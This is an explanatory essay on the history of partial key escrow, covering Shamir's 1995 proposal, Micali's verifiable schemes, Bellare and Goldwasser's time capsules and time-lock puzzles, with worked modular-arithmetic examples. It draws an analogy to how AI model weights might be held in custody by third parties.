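# Partial key escrow and the custody of AI model weights

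## Key escrow, model weights and what "partial" can mean

In partial key escrow, the owner of a secret key deposits only part of it with a third party. Anyone who later obtains that part must still compute the rest, so recovering the key is possible but takes a known amount of computing. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed the idea in 1995, during an American dispute about whether the police should be able to read encrypted telephone calls. A similar dispute has since arisen over the weights of AI models, the long lists of numbers that training produces and that a model needs to run. It concerns whether anyone besides the developer should hold a copy of the weights, and how much that copy should enable its holder to do.

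### Keys, hashes and shares

A key is the secret value needed to decrypt what a cipher has encrypted. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, compares it to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against someone who knows the combination. A computer stores the key as a string of bits (zeros and ones), and the number of bits is the key's length. A 40-bit key is one of 2^40 possible strings, about 1.1 trillion. Someone who has an encrypted message but no key can try the strings one after another until the message makes sense. This is called exhaustive search, and on average it succeeds after half the strings have been tried.

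Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) point out in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* that each extra bit doubles the list of possible keys, so ten extra bits make it more than a thousand times longer. A searcher can also divide the list among machines, and twice as many machines finish in half the time at the same cost per key. Key length sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, because the cipher may have a shortcut that avoids searching the whole list. Blaze and colleagues warn that cryptographers consider it rash to assume that a cipher has none.

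In a symmetric cipher the same key encrypts and decrypts, so two people must agree on a key in private before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key systems remove that step. Each user makes a matched pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that user, but only the private key will decrypt it, and working out the private key from the public one is infeasible.

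A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to a file that produces it, or find two files that give the same string. The owner of a secret can use a hash to make a commitment, a published value that fixes the secret without revealing it. She hashes the secret together with a long random number and publishes the result. The random number stops people from hashing a list of likely secrets and looking for a match. When she later reveals the secret and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that she has not swapped the secret for another. This proves that the secret has stayed the same, but not that it was the right one to begin with, which is a problem for every escrow scheme.

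Threshold sharing splits a secret among several holders so that a set number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Shamir (1979) does this with curves in *How to Share a Secret*. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The owner writes down q(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x², where the 3 and the 5 are random and the secret is the value at x = 0. She works modulo 17, which means dividing by 17 and keeping the remainder, and gives the five holders q(1) to q(5): 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11. Three points determine a curve of this type, so holders 1, 2 and 3 can compute 3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7. Holders 1 and 2 alone cannot narrow down the secret, because for each of its 17 possible values, exactly one such curve passes through their two points, and every value remains as likely as before.

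When any three of five shares are enough to recover a secret, the owner can still recover it after two holders lose their shares, while a thief who steals only two shares learns nothing about it. Shamir had in mind uses such as company cheques that three executives must sign.

### Depositing the whole key

Key escrow means depositing a secret key with a third party, called the escrow agent or trustee, who may release it under stated conditions. The first proposals were to deposit the whole key, but *Key Escrow Cryptosystems* (Denning, Brickell and colleagues, 1995) already allows for depositing "part or all" of it.

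Key escrow schemes were meant to keep wiretaps useful. In most countries the police may intercept a suspect's calls if they have a warrant, but if the callers use end-to-end encryption, the police can't decipher what they intercept. Hoyle and Mitchell, in *On solutions to the key escrow problem*, liken the escrow agent to a bank, which looks after its customers' money but also answers to the tax authorities when the law requires it.

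In *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems*, Micali (1993) complained of a "one-bit debate" in which the public could choose only between unconstrained privacy and none. He proposed instead that each user split her private key into five pieces and give one to each of five trustees, perhaps federal judges. Any four trustees together would know no more about the key than a stranger.

Plain secret sharing was not enough, because trustees could not tell whether their shares were genuine. A criminal could hand in fake ones. Micali therefore designed shares that trustees could check. One version of his scheme is for the Diffie–Hellman public-key system, in which a user picks a secret number S and publishes P = g^S, where g is a number common to all users and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Computing P from S is quick, but the system's security depends on the difficulty of recovering S from P. Under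 Micali's scheme, registration works as follows.

1. The user picks five random numbers, S1 to S5, and takes their sum S as her private key. She computes the public key P = g^S and five public pieces, t1 = g^S1 and so on up to t5.
2. She sends each trustee his own secret number and the matching public piece. He raises g to the secret number, checks that the result equals the public piece, signs the public piece and locks the secret number away.
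3. A key centre multiplies the five signed public pieces together. Adding exponents is the same as multiplying powers, so the product must equal P. If it does, the centre lists P in its public directory. If not, the user gets no listing.

The centre now knows that the five stored numbers add up to the right private key, although it has seen none of them. On a court order, the trustees hand over their numbers and the government adds them up, which Micali calls "essentially instantaneous". He also gives a version in which any three trustees suffice, because the user splits her key separately for each of the ten possible groups of three.

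The American government's own design was the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a classified algorithm. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced it on 16 April of that year. The programme was voluntary, and officials would need legal authorisation for a wiretap before they could obtain any keys. Each chip had a permanent key. With every call, it sent an extra field containing that call's temporary key, encrypted under the permanent one, so an agency with the permanent key could decrypt the call. According to Denning's *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* (1997), NIST and a division of the Treasury each held one component of the permanent key, stored on floppy disks in double-locked safes.

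The digital-rights group EFF (1993) protested that the administration had settled on the chip before any public discussion. Micali criticised the design because both trustees had to send their components to the factory that programmed the chip, so the factory "single-handedly knows" the whole key and could listen to calls without a court order. His own scheme let users choose their keys and ran in ordinary software. Kilian and Leighton (1994) report in *Failsafe Key Escrow* that the government had bought a licence to his technology.

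### When the trustees change

Both designs are full escrow. Dividing the key among trustees determines who must agree to release it, but once they agree, the government gets the complete key at once. In *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1996) state the objection that led cryptographers to look for an alternative. A trustworthy government may be replaced by an untrustworthy one, which could immediately recover every user's key and start scanning everyone's mail and files. They credit Shamir and another cryptographer, Gustavus Simmons, with raising the problem of a sudden change of power, and add that a firm's new management could do the same to its employees.

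Micali considered the danger and gave it little weight, calling the chance that an adversary would corrupt five federal judges out of five "absolutely remote". But a new regime could replace the judges instead of corrupting them, and he concedes that a totalitarian system would select its trustees by rather different criteria. He argues that a dictator would outlaw private cryptography anyway, so ordinary public-key systems would protect nobody either. That is a fair point about messages sent after the takeover, but it does little to address files and recorded calls from before it, which the deposited keys would also open.

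Bellare and Goldwasser wanted a system in which the government could read the messages of selected people but lacked the computing power to obtain keys in bulk. American export rules were a little like this, since they generally limited mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys, which the authorities could find by exhaustive search. But anyone else, including a business rival or a student, could find them the same way. Two French graduate students had recently broken a 40-bit key from the Netscape browser in a few days with idle university computers. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 card would find such a key in five hours on average, at about eight cents a key. Bellare and Goldwasser dismissed encryption this weak as something no individual or business could accept.

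### What a model's weights are

A current AI model is a fairly short program that does arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and everything the model has learned is in them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research institute RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. In SecurityWeek, the RAND researchers described weights as "just a very, very long series of numbers", often millions or billions of them and sometimes trillions.

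A trillion weights take up about two terabytes when each is stored in two bytes, as is common. A 128-bit key takes up sixteen bytes. So a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time, is far larger than a key but can still fit on a portable drive.

Anyone who has that drive can run the model with suitable computers and the program that goes with the weights. They do not need the training data, the researchers or the months of computing that went into the weights. According to research cited in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Jason Clinton, then in charge of information security at the AI developer Anthropic, told the magazine that he spent probably almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

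Under full custody, the developer would give a complete, readable copy of the weights to a custodian, a party that holds them on behalf of others. The custodian could test the model without asking permission, or keep it available if the developer went bankrupt. The custodian, or anyone who broke into its machines, could also misuse the model immediately. Under no custody, only the developer has the weights, and outsiders can examine only what the developer chooses to show them. Micali's complaint about a one-bit debate fits these two options well, though he was writing about telephones. The objection to full escrow also applies by analogy, since a custodian that deserves trust this year may have a different owner or government next year.

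### Three meanings of graded access

People who look for something between those two poles often speak of graded or partial access. The words cover three arrangements that work differently.

In partial key escrow, the trustee holds part of the secret and has to compute the rest. If 72 bits of a 128-bit symmetric key are deposited and 56 are withheld, an outsider has to search all 128 bits, while the trustee has to search only 56. Weak encryption, by contrast, presents the same obstacle to everyone. Blaze and colleagues estimated in 1996 that searching 56 bits on custom chips cost $38 a key. At that price, a government would have paid $38 to read one suspect's messages and $38 million to read those of a million people. Had the owners withheld only 40 bits, each key would have cost about a tenth of a cent, and the million around $1,000. The protection therefore depends on how much work the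 owner leaves for the trustee, and on the trustee having no shortcut.

Threshold sharing does not reveal a secret gradually, though it can also look partial because each holder has only a share. In the example with five holders, any three can recover the whole secret with negligible computation, while two learn nothing about it. A new government that takes over enough holders can therefore recover every secret they guard that same day. A share in Shamir's scheme is about as long as the secret, so splitting a trillion-weight model directly would require each holder to store about two terabytes. It is easier to encrypt the weights and split the key among the holders.

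Staged release widens access to a model step by step, for example from a service that the developer monitors to weights that anyone can download. Rules, contracts and software controls limit access at each step. A user of the monitored service has none of the weights, and a person who downloads them has all of them. Nobody at any step holds some of the weights and computes the rest.

Key escrow is partial only if whoever recovers the deposited bits must still search for the rest of the key. Partial escrow can be combined with threshold sharing, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. Shamir's 1995 proposal, as Bellare and Goldwasser describe it, split the deposited bits among several trustees, who would hold most of a key after pooling their shares and would still have to search for the remainder.

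## 1995: escrowing most of a key and leaving the rest to be searched for

Shamir first described partial key escrow in conversation at Crypto '95, a cryptography conference in late August 1995. Shortly before the conference, on 17 August, the American government had proposed letting firms export software encryption with keys of up to 64 bits if approved escrow agents held the keys, according to NIST (1995). The conference devoted a session to escrow, and Hal Finney (1995) wrote in *Crypto '95 report* that he was discouraged to find academic cryptographers enthusiastic about it as a new technical challenge.

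### Shamir's proposal

In Shamir's scheme, the owner of a symmetric key deposits all but k2 of its bits, so anyone who obtains the deposit can find the rest in at most 2^k2 trials. Later papers cite the idea as a private communication and give different figures. *Provable Partial Key Escrow*, by Azimian, Mohajeri and colleagues, reports a version in which the owner deposits eight bits of a 56-bit key, the length used by DES, the American standard cipher of the time. That leaves 48 bits to search for, which have 2^48 (about 281 trillion) possible values.

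In *Partial Key Escrow*, a message to the cypherpunks mailing list that same month, Ted Anderson suggested that the owner of a 128-bit key deposit 80 bits and withhold 48. Whoever holds the deposit again faces 2^48 trials, but an outsider has 2^80 times as many possibilities to search, roughly a trillion trillion. With the 56-bit key, an outsider has only 256 times as many as the trustee. The longer key does not add to the police's search, since they receive the extra bits from the trustees.

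Shamir used an even longer key when he presented the idea at a NIST workshop on escrow standards on 15 September. In Denning's summary of his scheme, each user has a fixed secret of 208 bits. The user or the manufacturer sends it to the escrow agent with 48 asterisks in place of the withheld bits, and the agent returns a signed receipt. The encryption software will not run without that receipt. For every new session or file, it picks 48 random bits, combines them with the fixed 208 and hashes all 256 down to the key length the cipher needs. An investigator who has obtained the 208 bits tries possible values for the other 48, hashing each candidate, until a resulting key decrypts the message. Denning estimates that this search takes one minute on special-purpose hardware.

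### A few keys but not millions

Anderson recalled that American police carried out about 1,000 wiretaps a year. At one minute per key, a single machine could find 1,000 keys in under 17 hours. It would need almost two years for a million keys and about 190 years for a hundred million. A new government that seized every deposited bit on its first day would need to already own about 10,000 of these machines to read everyone's messages that week.

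The random bits in Shamir's September version make bulk reading harder still. Because they change with every session or file, each search opens only one of them, whereas a single search would open everything encrypted by a user who kept the same 56-bit key. If a million people each sent ten encrypted messages a day, scanning them all would take ten million minutes of searching daily, enough to keep nearly 7,000 machines running around the clock.

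The delay also inconveniences the police. Edwards (1995), in *Friday's NIST Key Escrow FIPS Workshop*, reports that one question put to participants at the September meeting was whether the government needed access within two hours or continuous real-time decryption. A one-minute search fits easily within two hours, but an officer could not follow the first minute of a call live.

Anderson liked that the cost of searching for a key would remain even if every administrative safeguard failed. Everyone assumed that in the worst case somebody could illegally obtain Clipper keys for essentially nothing. If users withheld 48 bits of each key, that person would still have to pay to find the missing bits. Anderson admitted that this would not make any particular target much safer, since a government that badly wants one person's key will pay for the search. He thought it would benefit the privacy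 of the public "in aggregate".

But at the rate that Blaze and colleagues estimated in 1996, finding 48 bits would have cost only about 15 cents, so a hundred million keys would have cost around $15 million, which a national government could afford. *Seldom* (2024), a paper on anonymous communication, also points out that partial keys give less protection as computing power rises. According to Denning, Shamir's figures were "somewhat arbitrary" and could vary between users and over time, so he could have set the price higher. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes the early work as resting on a hope that cost would limit mass surveillance, and mentions a scheme in which each message costs between $1,000 and $1 million to recover.

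Ronald Rivest, who had invented the RSA public-key system with Shamir and Leonard Adleman, proposed at Crypto '95 to limit access by chance instead. As Finney describes it, every message would carry a field for the police, which they could read only with some probability p, and the sender could not tell which messages were readable. If p were one in ten, a criminal who sent 100 messages would have less than one chance in 37,000 of keeping them all private. However, the government could read that tenth without a key search and could scan it automatically. Shamir's scheme requires a search for each message but lets the government read any message it chooses.

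### Micali's guarantee: four primes

A trustee who receives eight bits from a user cannot tell whether they belong to her key. Micali (1995) addressed this problem in *Guaranteed Partial Key-escrow*, and his patent of the same title describes the solution in full. At registration, the trustee receives evidence that the deposited part is genuine and that the missing part is small enough to find. Micali allowed that the search might take a day or even a week in some cases, but the investigator would know in advance that it would not be wasted.

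One version is for RSA. An RSA public key contains a large number n, which the user normally makes by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who can factor n into those primes can obtain the private key. In Micali's version, the user multiplies four primes instead.

1. She picks two primes of 512 bits and two of 150 bits. Their product n is 1,324 bits long, and she publishes it.
2. She gives the trustee the two large primes and keeps the two small ones secret.
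3. The trustee checks the length of n. He also checks that his two numbers are different primes of 512 bits and that each divides n exactly.
4. If a court orders the key's release, the investigator divides n by the two large primes and factors what is left, a number of about 300 bits.

With small numbers, n might be 101 × 103 × 5 × 7 = 364,105. Someone who knows 101 and 103 can divide them out to get 35, which factors immediately into 5 and 7.

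The trustee never sees the small primes, but they can be recovered by factoring the number left over. That number has only about 90 decimal digits, whatever the user multiplied together, and researchers had already factored one of 129 digits. Finney heard at Crypto '95 that a newer method could factor a number of that larger size with about a sixth of the computing. The investigator can therefore find the two secret 150-bit primes without trying anything like 2^150 possibilities. Micali argues that for everyone else, the system is at least as secure as ordinary RSA with a 1,024-bit key.

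Micali thought a single trustee might be quite acceptable, since even a corrupt one would not have the whole key. He also described an arrangement with six primes, four of them large. Each of four trustees holds one large prime, and at least three must cooperate to make recovering the key only moderately hard.

### Proving that a hidden number is short

The Diffie–Hellman version needs a more elaborate check. The user's private key is again a number S, and her public key is P = g^S modulo a large prime p. She writes S as the sum of a number z of about 512 bits and a number y of 64 bits. The trustee receives z privately, along with g^z and g^y. As in Micali's full escrow scheme, he checks z against g^z and then checks that g^z times g^y equals P.

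He now knows that z and y add up to the right private key. But that could also be true if y were 500 bits long, which is too long for anyone to find by searching. The user therefore has to prove that y is short without revealing it.

In the version Micali works out in detail, the hidden part has 80 bits. He chooses p so that p − 1 = 2qQ, where q is an 80-bit prime and Q is a much larger one. Then A = g^(2Q) has only q different powers, because its q-th power is 1 and the sequence starts again. The user sets S = 2Qr + R, modulo p − 1. She deposits R and withholds r, but gives the trustee B = A^r and C = g^R. If B is a power of A, there are only q possible exponents, so r cannot be longer than 80 bits.

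For example, take q = 5 and Q = 3, so that p = 31, and let g = 3. Then A = 3^6, which is 16 modulo 31, and its powers are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A user who picks r = 3 and R = 7 has the private key 6 × 3 + 7 = 25 and the public key 3^25, which is 6 modulo 31. She sends the trustee R = 7, B = 16^3 = 4 and C = 3^7 = 17. He confirms that 3^7 is 17 and that 4 × 17 = 68, which is 6 modulo 31 and so matches the public key. She must still show that 4 is a power of 16 without revealing which power. With numbers this small the trustee could check the list of powers himself, but with 80 bits he would have to do the whole recovery.

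Micali uses a proof based on repeated coin flips. Working modulo 31, the user splits r = 3 at random into 1 + 2 and sends two numbers, I = 16^1 = 16 and J = 16^2 = 8. Their product is 128, which reduces to 4, the same as 16^3. The trustee tosses a coin to choose which number's exponent to ask for. If he asks for J's, she answers 2 and he confirms that 16^2 is 8. A single exponent gives him no information about r, because she chose the split at random. The two exponents together would add up to r, so she reveals only one and makes a new pair for the next round.

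A cheat might send B = 3, which is not a power of 16. She could choose I = 16 and J = 6, since 16 × 6 = 96, which leaves 3 modulo 31. But 6 is not a power of 16 either, so she has no answer if the trustee asks about J. Two powers of 16 always multiply to another power of 16, so whatever numbers she chooses, at least one is not a power of 16. Each coin toss has at least an even chance of exposing it, so her chance of passing ten rounds is at most one in 1,024.

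Micali doubted that a single trustee could go through these rounds with every user in a large country, so he adapted a technique by Amos Fiat and Shamir that lets the user prepare the proof alone. She writes down 100 pairs and puts them through a hash function, whose 100-bit output replaces the coin tosses. The trustee can recompute the hash and check her 100 answers at any time. The proof needs more rounds because a cheat can now retry in private. With ten rounds, she would find a lucky set of pairs after about a thousand attempts, but with 100 rounds she would need about 2^100.

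### A chip that reports half its key

Micali's hardware version uses a tamper-resistant chip with a 100-bit key. The trustee can supply 50 bits himself and let the chip generate the other 50 from electrical noise. Alternatively, the user can choose all 100 bits, and the chip encrypts the first 50 with an internal key that only the trustee knows and sends them with each encrypted message. The manufacturer can also make the chip wait for an activation signal, which the trustee sends only after he has received his 50 bits.

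The trustee can check that these bits came from a genuine chip. But he doesn't have an equation connecting them to a public key, which he would have with RSA or Diffie–Hellman, so he must trust that the manufacturer built the chip as described and that nobody has altered it since. An investigator who obtains the trustee's half of the key must still make up to 2^50 trials, four times as many as with Shamir's 48 bits.

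### Three drawbacks

Bellare and Goldwasser identified three weaknesses in partial key escrow. One, which Micali had tackled, was that the government cannot verify the bits it receives. If a user deposits eight false bits of a DES key, the police will discover the fraud only when they need the key and search 281 trillion possibilities without finding it. The signed receipt in Shamir's September version reduces this risk, but it proves only that the agent has a 208-bit number. A user who modified the software could presumably encrypt with a different number.

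They also objected that a trustee may be able to find the missing part before anyone releases the deposited part, which they called early recovery. In Micali's Diffie–Hellman scheme, the trustee receives g^y at registration and can start searching for y the same day. Bellare and Goldwasser found the same weakness in his RSA scheme. Shamir's September version appears to avoid it, because nobody can test a guess at the 48 random bits without the 208 bits hashed with them.

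The objection they considered most fundamental was that partial escrow works only if exhaustive search is essentially the fastest way to find the missing bits. They saw no reason to expect this of cryptosystems in general, because someone who knows part of a key may be able to use its structure to deduce more. In Micali's Diffie–Hellman scheme, for example, a hidden 80-bit exponent has 2^80 possible values, but a standard method called baby-step giant-step can find it by tabulating about 2^40 powers and then looking for a match, which takes roughly another 2^40 steps. For a 64-bit exponent, the same method needs only about 2^32 steps, or four billion.

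Micali's patent allows for such a "database" approach, so he expected the saving. The danger was that somebody would find a faster method. In 1996 Paul van Oorschot and Michael Wiener published new attacks on Diffie–Hellman keys with short exponents. Bellare and Goldwasser wrote that these attacks called Micali's assumption into question, and Azimian and colleagues state that the attack recovers the key in far fewer than 2^40 steps.

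A user can cheat the government by depositing false bits. Early recovery and mathematical shortcuts harm the user, who agreed to the deposit because she expected each recovery to take work. Micali's proof doesn't protect her from either, because it shows the trustee that the remaining work is small enough but doesn't assure her that it is large enough.

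## 1995 to 1997: making the deposit checkable and stopping early work

Bellare and Goldwasser wanted a deposit that protected both the trustees and the user. The trustees should know that the stated amount of work will produce the user's real private key. The user should know that the trustees cannot get the key with less work, which Bellare and Goldwasser's entry in Denning's catalogue of escrow systems describes as an assurance that the trustees have no shortcut.

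Their 1996 definition rules out shortcuts to a user's key. Suppose there are five trustees, of whom up to three may be corrupt. The corrupt trustees may break the rules while the user registers, pool everything they receive and then compute for years. When a fourth trustee joins them, they must still have all the stated work left to do. Recovering other people's keys must not help them find this user's key any faster. Until they have done the work, they must learn nothing useful about her key, not even a few of its digits.

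### Work done before the warrant

Micali's partial schemes fail this test because a trustee can start early. Bellare and Goldwasser published an example that uses the Diffie–Hellman system. A user's public key is P = g^(x + a), where x is a long number that the trustees hold in shares and a is an 80-bit number that she keeps. The user has to publish g^x so that the trustees can check their shares of x against it. Anyone can then divide P by g^x to get g^a.

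For example, take g = 2 and work modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps. If x = 7 and a = 2, the private key is 7 + 2 = 9, the public key is 2^9 = 6 and g^x is 2^7 = 13. Dividing 6 by 13 means finding the number that gives 6 when multiplied by 13. That number is 4, because 4 × 13 = 52, which is 6 modulo 23. Since 4 = 2^2, a is 2.

Baby-step giant-step needs about 2^40 steps to find an 80-bit a, which would take one computer about 13 days at a million steps a second. A trustee could do this without the other trustees or a court order, and could store the answer for as long as he liked.

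Bellare and Goldwasser imagine a party that plans to abuse the system once it wins power. It has a list of 10,000 important people and the help of one trustee, who works out *a* for each of them in advance. A hundred computers running at the speed above would finish the work in about three and a half years, less than one American presidential term. On taking office, the new government obtains orders for the 10,000 values of *x*, adds the stored values of *a*, and has every key the same day.

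Bellare and Goldwasser argue that early recovery is a threat even though recovering hundreds of millions of keys would take a long time, because nobody wants that many. Nor can the scheme assume that every trustee is trustworthy, since it has several in case one of them is not. Bellare and Goldwasser conclude that partial escrow with early recovery is not much better than full escrow and in some ways worse, because users believe they have a protection that they don't. People on a short list do lose the delay altogether, but the conclusion seems too harsh about mass surveillance, because the government must still run a separate search for each person, whenever it starts.

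An obvious fix is for each user to regularly replace *a* and publish a new public key, which would make the stored values useless. Bellare and Goldwasser rejected this because the changes would have to be very frequent and would overburden the centre that lists everyone's keys.

### Hiding the short part

The trustees can start early because anyone who has g^a can use it to check a guess at a. In *Verifiable Partial Key Escrow* (1996), Bellare and Goldwasser therefore kept g^x and g^a secret as well as x and a. They first circulated the scheme in October 1995 and presented it at a conference in April 1997. Their patent, *Time delayed key escrow*, gives the details.

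The scheme uses a kind of commitment that hides a number even from someone with unlimited computing power. To commit to a number z, the user picks a random number r and publishes g^z × h^r, where g and h are public numbers. For example, modulo 23 with g = 2 and h = 3, a user who commits to 0 with r = 4 publishes 2^0 × 3^4 = 12. But 2^1 × 3^8 is also 12, so a trustee who sees 12 cannot tell whether she committed to 0 with r = 4 or to 1 with r = 8.

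The user could change her answer from 0 to 1 only if she knew which power of h equals g. Here it is the seventh, which anyone could find by listing a few powers of h, but with a large prime nobody can find it. The centre that sets up the system takes h from a hash function's output, so users can check that nobody chose h with a known relation to g.

Registration then has four steps.

1. The user picks x and a, and her private key is S = x + a. She commits to x as a whole and to each binary digit of a separately.
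2. She reveals a single number w, which combines all the random numbers in her commitments. The trustees multiply the commitments together and check that the result equals P × h^w.
3. She shares x among the trustees with a method by the Danish cryptographer Torben Pedersen. It lets them check their shares against the commitment to x, so she does not have to publish g^x.
4. She proves that every commitment to a digit of a really hides a 0 or a 1.

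With the earlier numbers, x = 7 and a = 2, which is 10 in binary. If the user's random number for x is 1, she commits to x with 2^7 × 3, which leaves 16. The last digit of a is 0, so she can reuse the commitment 12 from above, whose random number is 4. The other digit is 1, and with the random number 2 its commitment is 2 × 3^2 = 18. That digit counts double, so the trustees square its commitment when they compute 16 × 12 × 18^2, which leaves 16. The user reveals w = 1 + 4 + 2 × 2 = 9, and 6 × 3^9 also leaves 16. The committed numbers therefore add up to her private key, and the trustees have not seen g^x = 13 or g^a = 4.

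The fourth step shows that a is short. Without it, a cheat could hide a number of several hundred bits where a single digit should be, and the multiplication would still come out right. The proof runs in rounds, as Micali's does, without showing the trustees which of the two digits she chose. A hundred rounds for each digit are enough for practical purposes, though the patent mentions an improved proof that replaces them with one exchange of three messages. The patent suggests an a of 96 bits, which leaves about 2^48 steps of work.

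If a court orders the key's release, enough trustees combine their shares to rebuild x. They compute g^x and divide P by it to get g^a, which they need before they can start searching for a. Until then, the corrupt trustees can't rule out any possible value of a, because each one would fit the public key with some value of x.

This meets the trustees' half of the guarantee and prevents early recovery. The user must still assume that nobody knows a faster way to find a short exponent than baby-step giant-step. Bellare and Goldwasser chose a prime p for which p − 1 is twice another prime, which rules out the attacks that van Oorschot and Wiener published in 1996 but cannot rule out undiscovered ones. The patent's partial schemes for RSA are weaker because they make the number with small factors public from the start, and the inventors concede that a government could begin factoring it immediately.

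### Sealing the whole key

By April 1996, Bellare and Goldwasser had come to think that partial key escrow was the wrong approach. Cutting a key in two reduces a cryptosystem's security in unpredictable ways, and each system needs its own method of cutting. They proposed leaving the key whole and sealing it in a time capsule, which encodes a secret so that opening it takes a set amount of computing.

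A simple capsule uses an ordinary cipher with a deliberately short key. The user encrypts her secret under a random 48-bit key and tells no one the key. She adds a random number, both unencrypted and encrypted under the same key, so that whoever opens the capsule can recognise the right key. Opening it means trying up to 2^48 keys. Someone who tries an eighth of them has about a one in eight chance of finding the right one, and knows nothing about the contents until he does.

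The difficulty of opening the capsule does not depend on the structure of the key inside, because the trustees hold no part of that key in readable form. The short-key cipher must still have no attack faster than trying every key, but the designer can choose it for that purpose alone, and users can keep their existing encryption system.

To prevent early recovery, the user splits the capsule among the trustees by threshold sharing rather than handing it over whole. In Denning's catalogue, Bellare and Goldwasser write that until the trustees combine their shares, they "would not even know" what computation to start. The arrangement also limits the damage from theft, because a burglar who copied every trustee's records would still have to open each capsule.

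A user can cheat by putting junk in the capsule, or by sealing it with a key too long for anyone to find in a reasonable time, say 100 bits. The trustees therefore have to check both the contents and the length of the sealing key. They can't do this by opening the capsule, because they would then have the user's escrowed key.

### One round of cut-and-choose

The solution is a cut-and-choose check. The user prepares many capsules, the trustees pick some at random for her to open, and if those are sound, the trustees accept that most of the others are. But if each capsule held the private key, opening one would reveal it. So in every round the user writes the key as the difference between two random-looking numbers and seals only one of them. For a Diffie–Hellman key S with public key P = g^S, one round works as follows.

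1. The user picks a random number u and computes v = u − S. She sends the trustees V = g^u.
2. She seals v in a capsule, using a fresh 48-bit key, and splits the capsule among the trustees.
3. The trustees choose 0 or 1 at random.
4. If they choose 0, she reveals u and they check that g^u equals V. The capsule stays sealed.
5. If they choose 1, she reveals v, the 48-bit key and the full details of how she split the capsule. They check that P × g^v equals V and that the key has the right length. Then they seal v again themselves, confirm that they get the same capsule and compare their shares with it.

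With the private key 9 and public key 6 from before, she might pick u = 5. Then v is 5 − 9 = −4, which is equivalent to 7 because exponents repeat every eleven, and V is 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. A trustee who receives u = 5 can check that 2^5 leaves 9. One who receives v = 7 can check that 6 × 2^7 also leaves 9, since 2^7 leaves 13 and 6 × 13 = 78 leaves 9. Neither trustee can learn anything about the key from their number alone, because each number is random. Subtracting v from u gives 5 − 7 = −2, which is equivalent to the private key, 9.

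For each round in which the trustees chose 0, they hold u in the open and v in a sealed capsule. When a court orders recovery, they take one of these rounds, rebuild its capsule, do the remaining work to find v, and subtract v from u.

A user who puts junk in one capsule has an even chance of escaping detection, because she is caught unless the trustees choose 0 in that round. If she spoils ten capsules, her chance falls to about one in a thousand. She might escape detection if she spoils only one or two, but the trustees could still use the many others.

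Bellare and Goldwasser give the parameters for five trustees, three of whom may be corrupt. Each trustee makes the choice in 50 of the 250 rounds, so the two honest ones make 100 random choices between them. The chance that the trustees need a second search is then at most 2%, and a third at most 0.6%. A rough calculation gives the 2% figure. About 50 of the 100 rounds that honest trustees control leave a sealed capsule, and if one of these is bad, a random pick will hit it one time in 50.

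This calculation leaves out what the three corrupt trustees might do with their own 150 rounds. They could tell the user in advance that they will always choose 0, and she could fill all 150 capsules with junk. About 200 capsules would then remain sealed, and only about 50 of them would be good. On these assumptions, a random first pick would fail three times in four. The trustees would still get the key, but they would need about four searches on average, four times the stated work.

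Any three trustees can conspire without learning anything about a sealed capsule. But because recovery needs four of the five, two trustees can block it completely by refusing to cooperate or losing their records.

The user can derive all the choices from a hash of what she has already sent, as in Micali's scheme, and submit everything in one message instead of waiting for each choice. For a 1,024-bit key, which takes up 128 bytes, 250 rounds produce, by a rough count, a few hundred kilobytes for each trustee to check. *Fair Encryption of RSA Keys* (2000) aims instead for a proof about as long as the key, though this requires a method designed for the specific system.

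### RSA keys and other keys

Micali's partial escrow for RSA required a public number with four prime factors, but time capsules work with an ordinary RSA number, which has two. The user relies on a fact about square roots instead of a difference. Modulo a product of two primes, a number with a square root normally has four, and any two that are not negatives of each other reveal the factors.

If the public number is 77, which is 7 × 11, then 2 and 9 are both square roots of 4, because 9 × 9 = 81, which leaves 4 modulo 77. Their difference is 7, a factor of 77. In general, the solver computes the largest number that divides both the difference and the public number, which is quick. In each round the user publishes a random square such as 4, keeps 9 to reveal and seals 2 in the capsule. The trustees can check whichever root they see by squaring it, but one root alone does not help them factor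 the number. According to Denning's catalogue, this was the first escrow scheme to achieve delayed recovery for RSA.

The same approach works for any key that is determined by a public value. For Diffie–Hellman and RSA, that value is the public key. A symmetric key has no public counterpart, so the user must first publish a commitment to it. She then splits the key into a random number and a remainder, commits to both and proves in each round that her commitments are consistent. Bellare and Goldwasser warn that these proofs may be slow in the most general case, which is why they looked for special methods for the two popular systems. Without a public value, the trustees could confirm that a capsule opens on time but not that its contents are correct. Model weights present the same difficulty because they have no public key.

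### Puzzles that many machines cannot share

A capsule with a 48-bit key guarantees an amount of computing but not a waiting time. If one computer needs a day to search for the key, 10,000 computers need about nine seconds, and luck can shorten the search further.

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for a problem that more computers could not solve faster. They mainly proposed it for sealed bids, diaries that stay closed for fifty years and other messages to the future, but they also suggested an escrow system in which the government could read a message only after a fixed period, such as a year.

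Their puzzle is to square a number repeatedly. Its maker multiplies two large secret primes to get n and picks a starting number. The solver must square it, keep the remainder modulo n, square that, and so on for a set number of times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the squarings cannot be split among several computers. If a machine can do a million squarings a second, the maker sets 86.4 billion of them for a delay of one day. She encrypts her message with a key of 160 bits or more, which is too long to find by searching, and uses the final result of the squarings to mask that key.

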